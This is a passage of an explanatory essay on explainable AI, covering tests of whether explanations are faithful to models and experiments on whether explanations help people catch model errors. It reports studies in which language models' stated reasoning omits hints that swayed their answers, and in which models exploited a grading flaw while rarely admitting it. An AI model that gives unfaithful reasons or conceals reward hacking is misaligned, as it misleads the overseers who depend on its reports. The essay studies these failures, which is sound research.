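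Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence when the parties are in conflict. This matters less for correcting a false income on file, since Marek has his own payslips and the bank gains nothing by keeping the error. But an applicant who wants to show that equally good models disagree needs the bank to train those models, choose them fairly and report the result, even though the result may count against the bank.

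## Tests of whether explanations are true to the model

Suppose a bank tells Dana that it refused her application mainly because of her income. Both European and American law require this statement to be true, so somebody has to check it. This is difficult because there is normally no known correct answer to compare it with. People need explanation methods because they don't already know what made a large neural network refuse an applicant like Dana.

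Researchers test whether explanations are true to a model by setting up situations in which they know part of the answer. They scramble the model, plant a flaw in it, remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, or apply several explanation methods to one output and compare the results. With language models, they add a hint to a question and check whether the model's stated reasons mention it.

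### Scrambled models

Many early tests concerned saliency maps, a kind of feature attribution that colours the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. People often judged these maps by eye, so a map of a bird photograph seemed right if it highlighted the bird.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the parameters of trained networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. A fully randomised network retains nothing from its training, so a map that reflects what the network learned should change. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one.

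Two methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how much the output moves when each pixel changes slightly, and GradCAM, which works on larger regions. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. The bird was still visible in its maps after several layers had been randomized. But when the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomization began.

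The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a map can easily conclude that the network recognised the bird.

Passing this test proves little, since a map can change with the model and still be wrong. Failing it is also less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object and passed. The task likely matters because a photograph with one object leaves little else for any map to highlight, whether or not the network has learned anything.

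### Planted flaws

An overseer wants an explanation to expose faults, so a more direct test is to build a faulty model and see whether the explanation reveals the fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a meaningless cue to every training image of one class. One cue was a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty, and the others were a striped pattern and a blurred background.

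They then confirmed that the flaw was present. A model counted as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the cue's class, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10%. For a faulty model looking at a tagged image, the ideal map highlights only the tag. The researchers compared maps using a similarity index on which unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

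| Comparison | Gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's map of a tagged image, against the ideal map | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound model's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Faulty model's map against the sound model's, on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

The first row is encouraging, since the maps highlighted the tag. But they also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag could not be sure that anything was wrong. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

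The last row represents an engineer who does not suspect the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. Their figures support this less clearly for three of the methods, which scored below 0.4. By their rule of thumb, such scores mean only weak similarity, so the faulty model's maps did look different from a sound model's. But an engineer with only one model has no sound model to compare it with.

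They also tested a method called TCAV, in which the user names a concept and measures how much the model's output depends on it. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but it detected the tag and the stripes only if the user thought to test for them. It missed the blur even when the user tested for it. In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and proposes a scoring method that works for every type of explanation.

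These results only partly support the premise that a faithful explanation shows when a model is wrong. An explanation can confirm a suspected flaw fairly well, at least when the flaw is visible. There is much weaker evidence that explanations reveal unsuspected flaws, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with.

### Removing the important inputs

The most common test of faithfulness, which needs no special model, checks whether removing the inputs an explanation ranks as important changes the output a lot, as it should if the explanation is faithful. In a deletion test, researchers blank out an image's top-ranked pixels step by step and measure how far the model's score falls. In an insertion test, they start from a blank image and restore the top-ranked pixels first.

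Removing pixels may lower the score because the model never saw images with holes in training, even if the missing pixels were unimportant. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises several attempts to fix this. ROAR retrains the model on images with the pixels removed, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar. ROAD fills the holes with estimated values instead of retraining. Its developers had found that the shape of the holes could itself reveal the correct class. Later methods such as F-Fidelity try to make the test less sensitive to unnatural images. For Dana, retraining has the drawback of testing a different model from the one that refused her.

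Researchers who run deletion tests also have to choose what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs, using random noise, a single colour, a local average and other replacements. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a replacement that suits it. Insertion tests gave more stable rankings, but 80% of their score came from images very unlike those the model normally receives.

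Picard and colleagues proved that this happens even with linear models. Suppose a score is twice input A plus input B, where A is 1 and B is 3. Setting A to zero lowers the score by 2 and setting B to zero lowers it by 3, so B seems more important. But if each input shifts by the same small random amount, A changes the score twice as much as B does. Both results describe the model correctly.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the replacement. They construct a model with four inputs that gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing each input on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points, respectively. The table compares three explanations of this score on three common criteria.

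| Explanation | Two inputs ranked highest | Error in predicting the effect of single removals (lower is better) | Points lost if only those two remain (lower is better) | Points lost if those two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does better on one test. Explanation A perfectly predicts the effect of removing a single input, but the two inputs it ranks highest are nearly useless without the others. This can happen because the inputs work in combination.

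Shanklin and colleagues think that "faithful" has no complete meaning until someone settles what the explanation is supposed to tell people, and they do not consider any of the criteria defective. The explanation "income and debt" might mean that the refusal depended on these two factors, that they were enough to cause it, or that changing them would move the score by a stated amount. The researchers rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that the criteria differ in which altered inputs they use, what counts as a match and how they combine the results.

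They apply this to a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. The procedure groups related inputs into factors such as credit history. It then takes the difference between the applicant's score and the score of an approved reference profile, divides it among the factors as SHAP does, and names the factors with the largest shares. The rules on notices support some of these choices and leave others open. Legislators wanted the notices both to discourage discrimination and to teach applicants where they had fallen short, and the best explanation for one purpose may not be the best for the other.

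Some tests are too easy to be useful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes measure faithfulness by whether the shares add up to the difference in the model's output. SHAP always passes this test because the method guarantees that they do. Dana's shares would still add up if the bank had swapped the ones for income and debt by mistake.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a stricter definition, under which an attribution is faithful if it predicts the effect of specified changes to within a stated tolerance and if training has prepared the model for inputs changed in that way. The second condition addresses the problem of strange images, but developers can meet it only if they plan for explanation before training the model.

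### When methods disagree

A bank that cannot test an explanation directly might compute several and check whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same output, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

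The researchers then measured disagreement among four gradient-based methods, LIME and a version of SHAP on four datasets. They compared which inputs each method ranked highest, in what order, and whether each input counted for or against the output.

- On criminal records with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants.
- On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.
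- On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.90) when both worked with large patches. Two gradient methods that worked with single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Explanations tended to disagree more for more complex models. When the researchers showed conflicting explanations to data scientists and academics, in 86% of responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

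The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME estimates how the output changes near Dana's application, while SHAP compares her with the average applicant. The harm comes from presenting either result as the only reason for the decision. A bank can also choose whichever result suits it, and people can produce misleading explanations to hide what a model relies on.

Agreement between repeated runs is also weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examined what happens when a developer sorts a numerical input, such as age, into bands. The share of the explanation that SHAP gave to age tended to change more when the model's output changed more (correlations of 0.42 to 0.76). For LIME, the correlation was only about 0.10. But LIME's results for a single case also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much from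 run to run as SHAP's, and this noise may have hidden a real effect, so the low correlation is not good evidence that LIME is robust.

### What attributions cannot tell anyone

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, cannot reliably tell us what a model would do if one input changed somewhat. Better software will not remove this limit. The methods in this family are complete, meaning that the shares they assign to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. They are also linear, meaning that if the inputs do not interact, each input's share is the same as if that input were considered alone.

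Suppose a bank's model uses only income. Dana earns $32,000 and scores 0.30, while the average applicant scores 0.50. Completeness means income must receive a share of −0.20. The table shows two models that fit this description.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate at $32,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Estimate at $34,000 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Average estimate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income's share | −0.20 | −0.20 |

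A small raise would help Dana under model A and hurt her under model B, but the share is the same for both. The share depends partly on how the model treats people very different from her, which doesn't show what happens near $32,000.

The theorem generalises this example. Suppose somebody uses the share to decide whether a model has some property, such as an output that rises with income. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the property when it is there, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case,

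$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \leq 1$$

A person who guesses "yes" 70% of the time without looking at the model does equally well, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3.

The result holds only if the input can vary around the case in question and the comparison group includes people outside that range. The possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near Dana with almost any behaviour elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are. The result doesn't apply to linear models, which any sensible attribution describes correctly, or to questions about extremely small changes, for which the plain gradient is perfectly accurate.

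This result is about the worst case, and training might never produce a model as odd as model B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and the gradient did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests were about single pixels, while people usually look at whole regions of a map, so the image result is less damaging to the methods.

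SHAP does correctly divide up the difference between Dana and the average applicant, but it is a mistake to treat the shares as advice about what she should change, or to assume that an input with a share near zero had no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues found that assumption in a study of which patients to admit to cancer trials.

They recommend asking the model directly. If its output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, then testing $n$ random values of an input within a distance $\delta$ will reveal an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

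$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and will never raise a false alarm. To find an effect of 0.01 within a distance of 0.05, when $L$ is 1, five tries are enough for a 92% chance. The number grows quickly if several inputs can change together, and reaches about 20,000 for ten inputs. A computer can still do that easily, though a borrower with a limit of 50 queries cannot. This result strengthens the case for letting people, or someone acting for them, submit altered applications.

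More recently, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that if inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable when the bank retrains it, and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. For instance, income and the ratio of debt to income carry much of the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally good model that relies mostly on the ratio. To be faithful to each model, the ranking has to change between them.

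Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their solution is to train at least 25 models, average the results and report ties where the order is unstable. This gives a fair picture of which inputs matter in general. But one model refused Dana, and the average of 25 does not describe it. Their theorem is also about how much inputs matter across all applicants, so it does not by itself show that the reasons in her notice are arbitrary.

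### Reasons that language models give

When a language model decides on Dana's application and explains its decision in a paragraph, deletion tests are of little use because the paragraph does not rank the inputs. Researchers use a hint test instead.

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours option C.
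3. If the answer switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the stated reasons mention the hint.

Answers can vary from run to run, so researchers have to allow for switches that would have happened anyway.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested whether explanations from GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 mentioned cues that had influenced their answers. In one version, the prompt included several worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. In another, the question came with a remark suggesting a particular answer. Both cues led the models to give more wrong answers. The suggested answer had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers, and of 426 explanations that supported such an answer, only one mentioned the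 cue.

Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which raised hopes that their stated reasons would be more complete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models by adding six kinds of hint to the questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

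Both models date from early 2025, and their rates may not hold for current ones. The test can show that an explanation left out a cause, but it can't show that an explanation is complete, because one that mentions the hint researchers already knew about may still omit other causes.

A bank could apply the same test to its own decisions. If changing Dana's postcode turns her refusal into an approval, but the model's stated reasons include only her income, the bank knows those reasons are incomplete. However, the bank has to suspect the postcode before it can run this test, just as the engineer had to suspect the hospital tag.

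### Looking inside the model

Researchers would like to compare a model's stated reasons with its actual computation, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) did so for some simple cases. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1, a method taught in school that gives the right answer but was not the one the model had used.

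Evidence like this is convincing because researchers can suppress or strengthen an internal feature, meaning a pattern of activity that seems to represent something recognisable, and see whether the output changes as expected. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Shortcuts such as SHAP work less well. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to estimate how much each of 116 internal features of a language model mattered, then checked the estimates by changing the features' strength. The estimates correlated only weakly with the actual size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) and did not predict whether a feature would push the output up or down. In one of the two set-ups, the weights of a simple linear model predicted the direction better, with a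 correlation of 0.41.

For now, researchers can look inside a model to show that a particular feature influenced a particular answer, and sometimes that a stated reason is false. They cannot show that an explanation is complete, because they would have to rule out every other influence, which is impossible while much of the model's computation remains unexplained.

### The case for approximate explanations

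Some critics conclude that post-hoc explanations have no place in important decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that such explanations must be wrong, because a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and make the model unnecessary. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) adds that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation challenges only an approximation made by a different system. He proposes that a separate, readable model do the reasoning in advance.

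*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate a model. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. A doctor likewise needs what the paper calls functional understanding, which includes being able to predict how a change in the patient's data would change the output. The paper cites an experiment in which explanations helped people make such predictions more accurately, and another in which radiologists judged X-rays more accurately with heat maps than with the model's output alone. A doctor with this understanding can better judge how much weight to give the output and can explain the resulting decision to the patient.

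They also suggest combining explanations with information about who designed the system, how well it performs and where it is known to fail. They see opacity as several problems, and think critics are wrong to reject a tool for not solving all of them.

Rudin's and Leonelli's arguments do not apply to counterfactuals, which can be exactly true and are easy to check. The defence also has a weakness, because physicists who ignore friction know roughly when doing so will give them wrong answers, whereas a doctor looking at a heat map usually does not know where the approximation fails. Some of the maps in the 2018 tests looked just as good for a network that had learned nothing, so those maps did not approximate the model at all.

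Hatherley and colleagues are right, however, that usefulness is a separate question from faithfulness. A deletion test measures how a model's score changes, which doesn't require anyone to read the explanation. An explanation can pass every such test and still be too long for a loan officer to use in the time available, or lead the officer to trust a score that should be checked.

The study with planted flaws gives an early indication of how large the gap can be. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). SmoothGrad maps had highlighted the tag in dog photographs well, with a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal map. Yet people who had those maps and knew in advance which kinds of false cue to look for gave a faulty model a median rating of 3. Only the people using TCAV rejected it,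 with a median rating of 2.

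## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

To test whether explanations help overseers, researchers give people advice from a model that is sometimes wrong, and show its explanations to only some of them. They need to compare people who see both the recommendations and the explanations with people who see only the recommendations. If they instead compare the first group with people who have no AI help, the recommendations alone might explain any improvement.

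Participants must be able to follow an explanation without already knowing the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that people who can solve a problem themselves don't need an explanation, while people with no background in the subject may not understand one. Its participants were therefore high school graduates, who judged a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems from competitive exams. The model must also make a fair number of mistakes. If it is nearly always right, people who accept every answer will do well, and the experiment cannot show whether anyone was checking.

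### Agreement, accuracy and error detection

Agreement is how often people follow the model, and accuracy is how many of their final decisions are right. Error detection is harder to score because it depends on how many wrong recommendations people override and how many right ones they also override. An explanation can improve one of these scores and worsen another.

Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a recommendation corrects the decision if the recommendation was wrong and causes a mistake if it was right.

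| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 80) | 16 | 7 |
| Agreement with the model | 72% | 85% |
| Mistakes in the final decisions | 8 + 16 = 24 | 12 + 7 = 19 |

With explanations, the officer catches only 8 of the model's errors instead of 12. Total mistakes still fall from 24 to 19, but only because the officer overrides fewer correct recommendations. An officer who accepted every recommendation would have made 20 mistakes, one more than the officer made with explanations.

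Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they act. The measure of the former is called sensitivity:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

Here the hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right recommendations that the officer overrides. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.50)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. An officer who overrides at random has a sensitivity of 0.

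Without explanations, the officer's hit rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.20, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1. With explanations, the rates fall to 0.40 and 0.0875, but the sensitivity is still about 1.1. The officer has become more reluctant to override recommendations but no better at telling good ones from bad ones.

The officer misses four more errors but avoids nine needless overrides, so the bank still gains unless a missed error costs more than 2.25 times as much as a needless override. A bank might accept this trade-off for small loans, but a clinic looking for skin cancer probably would not.

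### What earlier experiments found

People can overrely on a model by following its output when it is wrong. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) described the opposite failure, in which people rely on themselves and ignore correct recommendations. As an example of this, Buijsman reports an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with help from a model that was right 86% of the time. They kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with the model, and scored 53.9%, slightly below the 55.5% that people scored without help. Buijsman's example of overreliance is an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Recruiters with a model that was right 85% of the time put in less effort and did worse than those with a model that was right 75% of the time.

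In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works makes its errors easier to catch. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the simple formula behind the predictions, while others saw only the predictions. People who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But people who saw a formula were worse at correcting the model when it badly overpriced unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from what was odd about the apartment.

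The formula was the model itself, so it was a completely faithful explanation, and people understood it well enough to use it, but they still missed the errors. This suggests that a faithful, usable explanation doesn't necessarily show people when a model is wrong.

Explanations were little more help to professionals whose models had a planted bias. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from the biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with explanations in the form of X-ray heat maps. The roughly two-point difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

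Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. An average across tasks can hide explanations that help on some tasks and harm on others, but this result rules out a large benefit on every task.

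### Written explanations from language models

Most explanations in these earlier experiments were heat maps, scores or formulas, which people may find hard to read. Language models can now write a paragraph in plain English instead. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared such paragraphs with older formats. In the experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person looked at 12 photographs, and the model was right about 10 of them. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed with the model's help, in percentage points.

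| What people saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Paragraph from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the model was right also harmed more when it was wrong. Paragraphs came out ahead overall only because the model was usually right. If the effects held at other levels of accuracy, paragraphs would beat the prediction alone whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. The overall differences between formats were not statistically significant, but when the model was wrong, paragraphs did significantly more harm than the prediction alone.

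According to Xu and colleagues, the language model cited features that were only partly present or hard to see, such as an irregular border, and people without medical training found this convincing. It rarely invented symptoms. The people who followed the model's advice every time it was wrong had been less accurate than everyone else before they saw that advice (65.8% against 72.5%).

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong recommendations hardly affected the physicians, whatever the format, but they had named the right disease in only 11.5% of cases on their own, so they had few correct answers to lose. Better evidence that their training helped is that medical students relied on the model more in the same task. The physicians gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the paragraphs (17.7 points),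 although the difference could be due to chance. The paragraphs did help them judge how confident to be in their answers.

When people saw the model's advice before forming their own view, more of them followed it every time it was wrong. Among physicians, the increase was largest with paragraphs (19 points). Final accuracy was about the same whichever came first.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tone of a written explanation matters. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. All of them saw predictions from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

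None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the model more often when they had a neutral explanation than when they had only the prediction. The extremely persuasive text did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, and it made them slower to decide. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. This is weaker evidence than the result on accuracy, which tested a hypothesis the researchers had registered in advance.

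The experiment could have missed a small benefit. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and explanations lead people to follow an extra 5% of its right predictions and an extra 5% of its wrong ones. In 100 decisions they gain 3.5 right answers and lose 1.5, so their accuracy rises by two points. A change of that size would be hard to detect with 80 people for each type of explanation, and it would not mean that anyone had become better at spotting errors.

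### A field experiment on rejected ideas

People in online experiments have little reason to care about the outcome. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied people doing a real job. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 entries to an innovation competition, making 3,002 decisions. The evaluators worked without AI help, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

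The researchers have changed their account of the results over time. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an early version by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), emphasised that the rationales influenced evaluators at every level of expertise, and recommended that evaluators learn to work with AI. The 2025 version reported that evaluators made better decisions with the model's help than without it, but that adding rationales made them more likely to follow the model without improving their decisions further. According to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), the latest version is more critical, concluding that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not.

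According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the latest version by the consultancy Okoone, evaluators agreed with the model about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% for evaluators who worked alone. The rationales mainly changed which recommendations people followed. Evaluators who read one were especially likely to accept recommendations to reject entries, including entries that a panel of four experts would have advanced. They also let through fewer entries that the experts would have rejected.

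This change would not have shown up in overall agreement, just as the missed errors in the loan officer's case did not show up in accuracy. Lane and colleagues call a correct departure from the model a "productive override." They conclude that rationales suppress such overrides because people read the text instead of checking the entry.

The 2025 and 2026 versions describe the same experiment, so their disagreement is about the analysis. Both found that rationales did not improve decisions. It is less certain that people with rationales did no better than people without any AI. "Better" here means closer to the judgments of the four experts, who might be wrong about an untested idea. A matching registration in the AEA RCT Registry lists a planned sample of around 400 participants, which would have given more precise results.

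### Explanations that people hardly read

Explanations can only help people catch errors if people read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) meant to compare several explanation formats, but found that participants had mostly skimmed the explanations. They predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Some also saw which facts about the student had most influenced the suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

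In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation.

This does not mean they were careless. The hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. People who decided quickly were also no less accurate than people who took longer. This is a sensible way to save time, but if the person and the model make the same mistake, the person has no reason to read the explanation that might have revealed it.

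When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, a sensitivity of only about 0.4. Text explanations were especially persuasive to people without AI experience, who switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with AI experience who saw text switched less often, 36.9% of the time when the AI was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. The groups in these breakdowns are small, and Spillner and colleagues treat the results as descriptive.

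People's final decisions were right 72.3% of the time, compared with 65.5% for their first choices. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%. So the AI made people more accurate, but they would have done about as well by copying its answers.

### When explanations helped

Other experiments have found that explanations reduce overreliance. The most informative is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people. An AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and was sometimes wrong. In some versions, the explanation was a route highlighted on the maze. On hard mazes, where tracing the route was much quicker than solving the maze, people with this explanation followed fewer wrong suggestions. On easy mazes, where people could find the exit themselves, it made little difference. Explanations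 that were harder to read helped less.

De Jong and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest. According to Buijsman, overreliance fell and performance improved. Doing some of the work may also keep people from accepting an answer just because the explanation looks complete.

Spatola (2024), which found that people relied less on a puzzle-solving chatbot if it gave reasons, also tested what happened when the chatbot got worse. People who saw only answers kept relying on it as much as before, and those who had relied on it most did worst. The reverse happened with the photographs of skin. One likely reason is that readers can check a puzzle's solution step by step, whereas members of the public can't tell whether a mole's border is irregular enough to be dangerous.

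Explanations can also reduce reliance outside the laboratory. MIT Sloan describes a study at a large fashion company, where staff were more likely to accept advice from a model they could not interpret than from one whose workings they could see. The researchers suggest that people who can see how an algorithm works may believe they understand it. Lower acceptance may mean more needless overrides, so it is not necessarily an improvement.

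*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable recent result for professionals. In the experiment, 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 patients each. Some worked alone, while others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a short standard answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists shown the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone and 7.2 points more often than those shown the standard answer.

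Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only in part.

| Format | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists who followed it when it was right | Radiologists who followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first choice) | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
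| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% to 94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the model's explanation was correct. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were much better at rejecting wrong diagnoses than those shown a ranked list, but no better than those shown the standard answer, which usually included a sentence or two of reasoning. They outperformed the standard group because they followed correct advice more often and because they received better advice, since asking GPT-4 to reason step by step had made it more accurate. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at patients for whom every format gave the right diagnosis or every format gave a wrong one, but this excluded the cases where the formats differed most.

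Explanations can expose discrimination as well as wrong predictions. In Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), participants played a lender who used an AI's estimates of default risk. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or borrowers who were not white, participants were more likely to override it, even though following its recommendation would have made the most profit. Because they were objecting to the AI's reasons, a measure of accuracy would not count these overrides as successes.

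But when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. They were less likely to avoid explanations that seemed purely financial, or when the borrowers' demographic details were hidden, which suggests that they preferred not to know about the discrimination. Explanations can't protect borrowers if loan officers have a reason to avoid reading them. Chan also found that people undervalued explanations that complemented their private information and would have made their decisions more accurate.

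### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these results. They argue that overreliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against what they expect to gain. On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking seem worth the effort.

The idea can be written as a simple rule. A person will check a recommendation if

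$$p \times q \times L > c$$

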